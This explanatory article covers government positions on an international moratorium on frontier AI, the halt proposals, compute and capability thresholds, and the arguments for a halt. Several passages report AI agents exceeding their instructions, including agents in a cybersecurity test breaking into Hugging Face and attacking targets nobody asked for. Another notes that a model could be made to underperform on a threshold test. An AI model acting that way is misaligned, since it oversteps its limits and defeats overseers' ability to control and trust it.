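# Government endorsement of an international moratorium on frontier AI development

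## What a moratorium on frontier AI is and what it means for a government to endorse one

A moratorium on frontier AI is an agreed halt to building the most capable general-purpose AI models, either for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The idea became widely known in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. Since then, scientists, campaigners, legislators and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have asked for a halt or at least a slowdown. A government endorses a moratorium when it publicly states that it supports one, with or without conditions.

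Public debate about "stopping AI" conflates quite different things. A company that suspends a training run and a backbencher who introduces a bill both make headlines, but neither commits a government to anything. Distinguishing such events requires a few definitions, starting with what a moratorium would halt.

### Frontier AI and how developers build it

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, from writing software to interpreting images, while a narrow system does only one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. "Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, also uses the term loosely. The loose definition matters because the systems it covers change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when the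 open letter came out, but by December 2026 it is far behind.

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on hand-written rules. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network enormous quantities of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

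In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers can also improve performance without changing the weights. "Reasoning" systems use extra computing to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and developers add software that lets models browse the web or run code. During 2025, the gains came increasingly from these later steps and less from size. Developers also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

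A moratorium that halted only large pre-training runs would let much AI development continue. A company could keep improving its existing models, and its weaker rivals could keep learning from its products.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is usually defined as AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) instead defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. That definition covers a narrower range of tasks than the usual one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is supposed to be the lesser achievement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed all humans at most tasks but did badly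 at a fair number of others would therefore be superintelligent by Hardin's definition but fall short of AGI by the report's. The definition of superintelligence is still under debate, as a British minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 (Westminster Brief).

President Trump announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI would be renamed "superintelligence", according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026), so later official US texts may use the word for any kind of AI.

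An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The oldest is the United Kingdom's, which was founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its job is to provide information. The minister who spoke in January 2026 said that it helps the government identify emerging risks and that existing regulators draw on its findings.

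### Halting, banning and slowing

A moratorium has a planned end, which can be a set date or the point when certain conditions hold. The signatories of the 2023 letter proposed one lasting at least six months. A prohibition is a ban with no planned end, and its advocates usually want it to cover superintelligence rather than all frontier AI. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

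Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked AI companies to "pace the frontier". *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this as slowing down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said they backed the idea but did not help with the details.

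Someone can also want the ability to slow down without yet wanting to use it. In a television interview quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car that has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. The phrase "pacing the frontier" could mean either building the ability to slow down or using it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement with that title. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei also signed the statement, and by September he was asking for the slowdown itself.

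### Whose word counts

A company's pause is a business decision that the company can quickly reverse. OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause. OpenAI's decision is not evidence of what the United States government wanted.

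Parliaments cause more confusion because their members are part of the state. In July 2023 the House of Lords had before it a motion that the House "takes note" of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation (House of Lords Library, 2023). Such a motion lets members debate a subject without deciding anything. A backbench bill would change the law if Parliament passed it, but it remains its sponsor's proposal. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister to support one such bill, a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, so it would be wrong to write that "the UK" had called for a ban. The Sanders bill in Washington is likewise its sponsor's proposal.

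Expert warnings from within government are a subtler case, but they do not amount to endorsement. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a peer quoted AISI on the worst-case possibility of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AISI is part of the government, but its assessment of a risk does not commit the government to a particular response. UN officials also cannot endorse anything on behalf of member states, however strongly they argue for it.

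Ministers and heads of government endorse a moratorium when they support a halt on behalf of their government, in a written answer, a statement to parliament or a declaration they sign in office. A minister who says only that AI is dangerous, or that countries should cooperate on it, has not endorsed a moratorium.

A treaty obligation goes beyond endorsement, and a government could endorse a moratorium for years while no treaty existed. The UK Government's *FST letter on AI governance* mentions two international texts that illustrate the difference. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is a political statement that creates no legal duty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK signed in September 2024, is a treaty, though a state normally has to ratify a treaty before its terms bind it.

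### A scale of government positions

Positions that fall short of a treaty still vary widely, and a six-level scale helps to keep them apart.

| Level | Position | Invented sentence of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Favours acceleration | "We will clear the way for our developers to build the most advanced AI first, and we will oppose international limits on their work." |
| 1 | Testing and standards | "Our institute will test the most capable models, and we will agree common safety standards with our partners." |
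| 2 | Wants the option to slow down | "We will work with other states on the means to slow frontier development, so that they are ready if we ever need them." |
| 3 | Supports a moratorium if others join | "We will halt frontier training in our territory if the United States and China do the same and accept inspection." |
| 4 | Calls for a moratorium without conditions | "We call on all states to agree now to halt the training of models beyond today's frontier." |
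| 5 | Halts work at home | "From 1 January nobody may train a frontier model in this country, whatever other countries decide." |

Endorsement begins at level 3, where a government supports a halt. At level 2 it supports only the capacity for one, although the two positions can sound very similar, especially in diplomatic prose. For example, a government that says "We rule nothing out" is at level 2 at most.

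The example at level 3 is a conditional commitment, a promise to halt if named other states or developers also halt. A government can also reach level 3 with a vaguer condition, such as supporting a moratorium "provided that all relevant countries take part". Vague conditions are easy to offer because nobody can say when they have been met. Conditional commitments resemble the if-then commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks, except that they depend on what other states or developers do, whereas a company typically promises a safeguard if its own model reaches some level of capability.

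The levels rank how far a stated position goes, not how much the government gives up or how much the position achieves. A country with no frontier developers can call for an unconditional moratorium (level 4) and give up almost nothing, while a level 3 promise could require a country that hosts a leading lab to give up a great deal. Level 5, a unilateral halt, does not necessarily include endorsing an international moratorium, because a government might stop work at home without ever asking other countries to follow.

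Each activity is also worth scoring separately, because a government could call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence while wanting only testing for the frontier models that companies are training now.

### From the 2023 letter to the surge of 2026

The open letter is dated 22 March 2023. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditing. The signatories explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general. They addressed the labs first, but wrote that if the labs could not arrange a pause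 quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

On 30 March a member of the House of Lords asked the British government whether it planned to raise the six-month pause with its partners on the UN Security Council (question HL7071, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Foreign Office replied on 17 April, acknowledging that more powerful AI would bring new risks. It endorsed a "collaborative approach" with international partners and noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

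That last remark is fair about whom the letter addresses, but it leaves out the letter's fallback. The answer, which rates level 1 on the scale, does not mention the Security Council and neither accepts nor rejects a pause.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also records a Commons answer from the same day, in which Paul Scully, the minister responsible, passed on doubts about whether some of the signatures on the letter were genuine. He then described the government's plans for a central function to monitor AI risks and called them "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. He could say so because the signatories had asked for better oversight as well as a pause. He did not comment on the pause itself. He also pointed to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year.

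The next big appeal had no time limit and a different target. On 22 October 2025 the non-profit behind the 2023 letter released a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Hardin cites a US poll, released with the statement, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll is at best a first indication of the public's view because the campaigners released it themselves.

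Supporters of the statement disagreed about what it called for. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety used "moratorium" in its headline, which is defensible on a strict reading because the statement includes conditions for lifting the ban. But the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether those conditions are met, and nobody can predict when they will be, so "prohibition", the signatories' own word, is the safer label.

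Calls multiplied in 2026. In June, Anthropic argued in a blog post that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The same statement from a government would be level 2. A day earlier, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. The Hugging Face breach and the lab employees' statement followed in July.

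In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation by the companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Amodei had called for pacing two days before Türk's letter, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) describes his call as a proposal for a coordinated slowdown. The General Assembly followed. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists that week's events, including a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control, and Trump's rejection of any international scheme to govern the technology.

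Civil society groups made the request that most directly fits the definition of a moratorium. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records the request. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reports that members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, were among those who joined in October.

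## Reading what a proposed halt would cover

In September 2026, civil society groups called for an "immediate global moratorium" on frontier AI. A minister could endorse that phrase without knowing whether it means switching off chatbots already in use or only cancelling next year's training runs. Seven questions establish what a call covers, whether it is an open letter or a draft treaty.

1. **What activity stops?** It could be training new models, research into better algorithms, public release, sale or investment.
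2. **Above what threshold?** Nobody wants to halt spam filters, so a proposal needs a line, which its drafters can draw in computing power, in capability or just in words.
3. **What triggers it?** Some halts would start at once. Others would wait for a danger sign, or for enough states to sign.
4. **Who must join?** The answer may be every state, two superpowers or a handful of companies.
5. **How long does it last?** The 2023 letter had a minimum of six months. Most later proposals have no fixed length.
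6. **What ends it?** If there is no date, somebody has to establish that a condition holds.
7. **Who enforces it?** A regulator with the power to fine is very different from a company that checks itself.

If a call for a halt leaves one of these points unspecified, a government that endorses it either settles the point itself or accepts whatever others decide later.

### The civil society call, clause by clause

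Media Rights Agenda reproduces the joint statement, which came out on 29 September. The "60+" in the Business and Human Rights Centre's headline includes individual experts as well as organisations.

The list of activities to be halted varies between paragraphs. In their opening sentence, the signatories want to stop development, deployment and sale, and they later ask companies to cease the same three activities. They ask governments for a moratorium on development, financing and sale, which omits deployment and adds financing. This may just be loose drafting, but deployment includes running models that are already on the market, and a government would have to decide whether people keep access to them.

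The threshold is set in words, with frontier AI defined as "advanced or autonomous AI models" that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. The signatories also list mass fraud among the harms AI is already enabling, and a fairly ordinary model can write convincing scam messages. On a broad reading, the halt would therefore cover models well below the frontier.

The signatories want governments to act immediately, without waiting for a trigger, and to start negotiating a binding agreement at the same time. A government that endorsed the call would be at level 4 on the scale of positions, but one that carried it out would be at level 5, because it would stop work at home before any treaty existed.

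Five conditions would have to hold before the moratorium ended:

- independent certification of models against internationally agreed standards, including effective shutdown mechanisms
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives
- a prohibition on systems that nobody can reliably control
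- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

Most of these conditions are laws that governments could choose to pass, which makes them easier to meet than the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 superintelligence statement. But a few stubborn states could delay the international standards for years. The fourth condition is a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI building more capable successors) where it could outpace people's ability to contain it. Some development would therefore stay illegal after the moratorium ended.

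### Two ways of prohibiting superintelligence

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which is also the aim of the bill that MPs and peers backed in September. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and banning some steps towards it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. Strictly speaking, a 20-year ban is a moratorium. Because the prohibition depends on what a system can do, a regulator would need some way to recognise the forbidden capability.

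The most exact proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

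The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and other states would join for the benefits or under threat of sanctions. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt a project that stayed outside the treaty. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

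The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would also ban training much weaker models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are openly available models from 2025 that are far behind today's frontier, yet both exceed the treaty's limit, so training either of them again would be forbidden. A government might endorse a ban on superintelligence because it sounds narrower than a moratorium on frontier AI, then find that the only worked-out version covers more than such a moratorium would.

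### Options, speed limits and evolving limits

The proposals from inside the industry are milder. Anthropic's June 2026 statement concerned the option of a global, verified pause, and the July staff letter was also about an option. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that an international framework could slow development if risks outpace human oversight. The framework's effect would depend largely on who decides that this has happened.

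In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Deccan Chronicle dates to Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that it is time to slow down. His reasons are that AI is speeding up AI development and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

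It would be a mistake to cite *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) or its predecessor in support of a moratorium. The predecessor says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and *Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Enforcement was the weak part of the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. That seems right, and Amodei's sequel partly addresses it by outlining legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed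 limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as adding that complying with such a law should not protect a company from liability.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. The proposal amounts to a series of short conditional halts, and a lab with good enough safeguards might never have to stop.

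"Open" in the table marks a matter left for later.

| Proposal | What stops | Threshold | Trigger | Who joins | Length | What ends it | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society call | Development, financing, sale; in places deployment | Potential for severe or widespread harm | None; starts at once | All governments, companies and investors | No fixed term | Five conditions | Governments, later under a treaty |
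| ControlAI's ban | Building superintelligence | Capability, in words | Law or treaty takes effect | States | 20 years in the 2024 plan | End of the term | States |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs, some research | 10²⁴ FLOP; approval from 10²² | Treaty takes effect | US and China, then all states | Perhaps decades | Superintelligence can be built safely | Coalition led by US and China |
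| Anthropic's statement and the staff letter | Frontier development, in part or whole | Open | Risks outpace oversight (staff letter) | International | Temporary | Open | Open |
| Amodei's pacing | Some of the speed; training continues | Rate of progress | Already met, in his view | Democracies, then others | Open; he would value "an extra year or two" | Open | Evaluators, later the law |
| OpenAI's limits | Crossing the next limit | Capability relative to people | A model nears a limit | Frontier labs | Until safeguards are ready | Proof of safeguards | Open |

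### A paused release and a halt in training

News outlets gave conflicting accounts on 30 November 2026 of what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also called it a release pause. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay in training.

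The training delay is the better documented of the two. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no particular incident had prompted it. The release pause apparently ends on a different condition. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that it lasts until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm. These are probably two decisions from the same essay, and each headline covers only one. Neither decision took existing models off the market.

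A release pause keeps a model from customers, but staff can still use it, a thief can steal its weights, and it can help to build its successor. A training halt prevents the more capable model from being built at all.

Judging the frontier by the models on sale can miss more capable ones that a developer has not released. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes charts that Anthropic published on 4 December. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale.

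*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has also set a 14-day wait before it uses a new model internally to improve later ones. The wait is short, and Anthropic sets this and the other terms without needing outside agreement. It chose when to start the six-week delay, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to extend it if "not satisfied" by January.

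### Working out training compute

A threshold in FLOP has the great advantage that a developer can work out before a run whether it will cross the line. For the pre-training of a standard language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights), and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

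Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Line | FLOP | What crossing it means | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower line | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 630 times over |
| Draft treaty, upper line | 10²⁴ | Illegal | 6.3 times over |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties | 63% of the line |
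| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | 6.3% of the line |

The same run is a serious breach under one text and unremarkable under another. The thresholds aren't fully comparable, since crossing the EU or California threshold triggers paperwork and testing, while the treaty bans runs above its upper threshold. Still, a government that said it supported "a compute threshold" would commit itself to almost nothing until it named the number. To train on 15 trillion tokens and stay under 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

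Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the compute formula should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so using the larger figure would overstate its training compute about 18-fold. A moratorium text should therefore count operations rather than model size.

The same kind of arithmetic can check the treaty's chip limit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision labs commonly use for training, and a well-run job might get 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit protects the ban fairly well. But they would reach 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval, in about 18 days. Someone with half a million dollars could do such a run, and the authorities would need a way to detect it other than looking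 for big data centres.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

A line in FLOP limits the amount of computing, while the worry is about what a model can do. The two drift apart as developers find better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that rate holds, a run at a fixed threshold T is worth, after t months,

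**T × 2^(t/8)**

in today's terms. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. After about four and a half years, it would match a run of 10²⁶. The 70-billion-parameter example, which falls short of the EU line, would do as well as a run exactly on that line only about five months earlier.

Epoch AI's estimate rests on models from 2012 to 2023, before AI did much of the research. If the halving time were four months, the four and a half years would shrink to a little over two. But a low threshold may erode more slowly, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* His example, which uses invented numbers, is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient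 at 10²⁵. He wants AI companies to publish the data needed to study progress properly. Until they do, any estimate of when a threshold will stop working is rough.

Recent evidence suggests that the higher compute thresholds already miss some frontier models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to algorithms and said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has wanted regulators to use 10²⁵ instead. At Epoch AI's rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 27 months of algorithmic progress.

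*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that McCandlish's figure includes post-training. The post calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough. In a reply, another user, Vladimir Nesov, cautions that McCandlish spoke of "most" Claude models, so the very strongest may have used more. The treaty's 10²⁴ line is also a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, a margin that a cautious drafter would presumably want for such cases.

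Post-training also weakens a threshold, because the formula above covers only pre-training and a lot of capability now comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general capability.

Distillation takes even less compute. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model for one pass on 1,000 worked examples from a stronger model, each 10,000 tokens long, takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than 2,000 times below the treaty's lower threshold. A text must therefore specify whether it counts only the new operations or also those used to train the original model. The EU counts training compute cumulatively. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make their thresholds less effective, so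 they would let the coalition change the numbers and would also restrict research. Research is much harder to police than chips, but without restrictions on it, their compute limit would not stay effective for long.

### Why superintelligence is hard to define in advance

A prohibition on superintelligence would target what people fear, but small changes in the definition would greatly change which systems it covers. The definitions all compare an AI system with people across a range of tasks. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. Under a law with that wording, a system that could automate AI research and break into any computer network would remain legal if it was still poor at one cognitive task people do well.

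If the law refers to *most* tasks, as in the version Hardin quotes, somebody has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Depending on the list, the ban might apply to models that already exist.

A worse problem is that an inspector following the definition could often confirm a breach only after the banned system existed, because developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. This would be tolerable for most banned things, since the authorities could destroy the object and punish the maker. But supporters of this ban think a superintelligent system might prevent people from switching it off.

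OpenAI's limits are set relative to people, and Altman and Brockman would let them rise as human capabilities grow. A further difficulty is that if "people" means people working with the latest AI tools, each new release could raise the limit for the next one.

A ban could instead cover something that comes before superintelligence and is easier to observe. The MIRI treaty is meant to halt progress before any system can automate AI research, and Amodei's speed limit concerns full recursive self-improvement, a laboratory process that outsiders could watch as it develops. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A law would still have to specify how much automation is too much, but regulators could track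 the share of research done by AI from month to month, which nobody can do with superintelligence.

### Capability tests and perplexity as thresholds

A capability threshold halts development when a model passes a test. The test could use the time horizon measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A treaty might, for example, set the limit at 100 hours.

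Such a test captures gains from every source, including algorithms and post-training, so it doesn't lose force over time as a compute threshold does. But developers can run it only once a model exists, although they could test unfinished versions during training. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Companies normally want high scores, but a company that would have to stop at 100 hours has a reason to score 95, and it can deliberately make a model do badly.

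Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure on 22 November. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and a lower value means better prediction. For each token in a test passage, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

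Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes an industry-wide metric. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, explains that labs would adopt the common limits individually. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone.

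Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. That is the advance warning that capability tests lack. As a limit, though, he finds three drawbacks in it. The plainest is that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds later. oaoage gives these figures from his article:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
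|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken it, while OpenAI's o3 would have stayed well within it despite scoring 12 points higher on the index. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed, but the index score rose by 22 points.

Kaplan also objects that, once a limit was in force, companies could shift their measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends. He adds that a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Kaplan works for a competitor of the company that proposed the measure, but he published his own firm's loss curve along with the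 criticism, and the o3 comparison is hard to dispute.

He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That is probably better than using any single measure, but measures can conflict, as loss and capability do for o3. An agreement that uses several must specify whether exceeding one threshold is enough to stop a company, and who decides.

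## Weighing the arguments for and against a halt

"Halt" here means that nobody trains models beyond today's frontier, while people keep using the models that already exist. If every developer in every country obeyed a halt, the objections that rivals would carry on or that nobody could enforce the rules would no longer apply. The remaining question is whether such a halt would be good. A government that thinks it would not be good has no reason to study verification.

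### Capability and oversight

Most calls for a halt use some version of this argument:

- AI systems are gaining capability faster than people are learning to direct and oversee them.
- A capable system that nobody can direct or oversee could do severe harm.
- During a halt, capability would stay roughly where it is while work on oversight continued.
- Therefore a halt would lower the risk of severe harm.

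The evidence on capability is good, at least for software. Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves are less certain than the doubling time, because a plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

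Models are weaker at judgement. METR asked some of them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Nobody has drawn a comparable curve for oversight, so the claim that it is falling behind depends on scattered evidence. In October Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that neural networks may be much easier to read than his colleagues had assumed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the idea little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%. Oversight also fell short in practice during the summer of 2026, when agents from leading companies exceeded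 their instructions and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge.

In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, a commentary for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender instead blame those incidents on poor security. They think that talk of "rogue" models lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. They may well be right about the cause. The companies' oversight failed either way, but the cause affects the remedy. If carelessness was the problem, security rules and liability might fix it with much less disruption than a halt.

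The argument for a halt also depends on oversight research continuing to succeed while development stops. Campaigners tend to take this for granted, but it is the most important assumption in their case.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument for a halt becomes more urgent if AI is speeding up AI research. Better models would then help produce their successors sooner, people would have less time to notice a problem and respond, and a delayed halt might come too late. On this view, governments should stop development before AI research can run largely without people.

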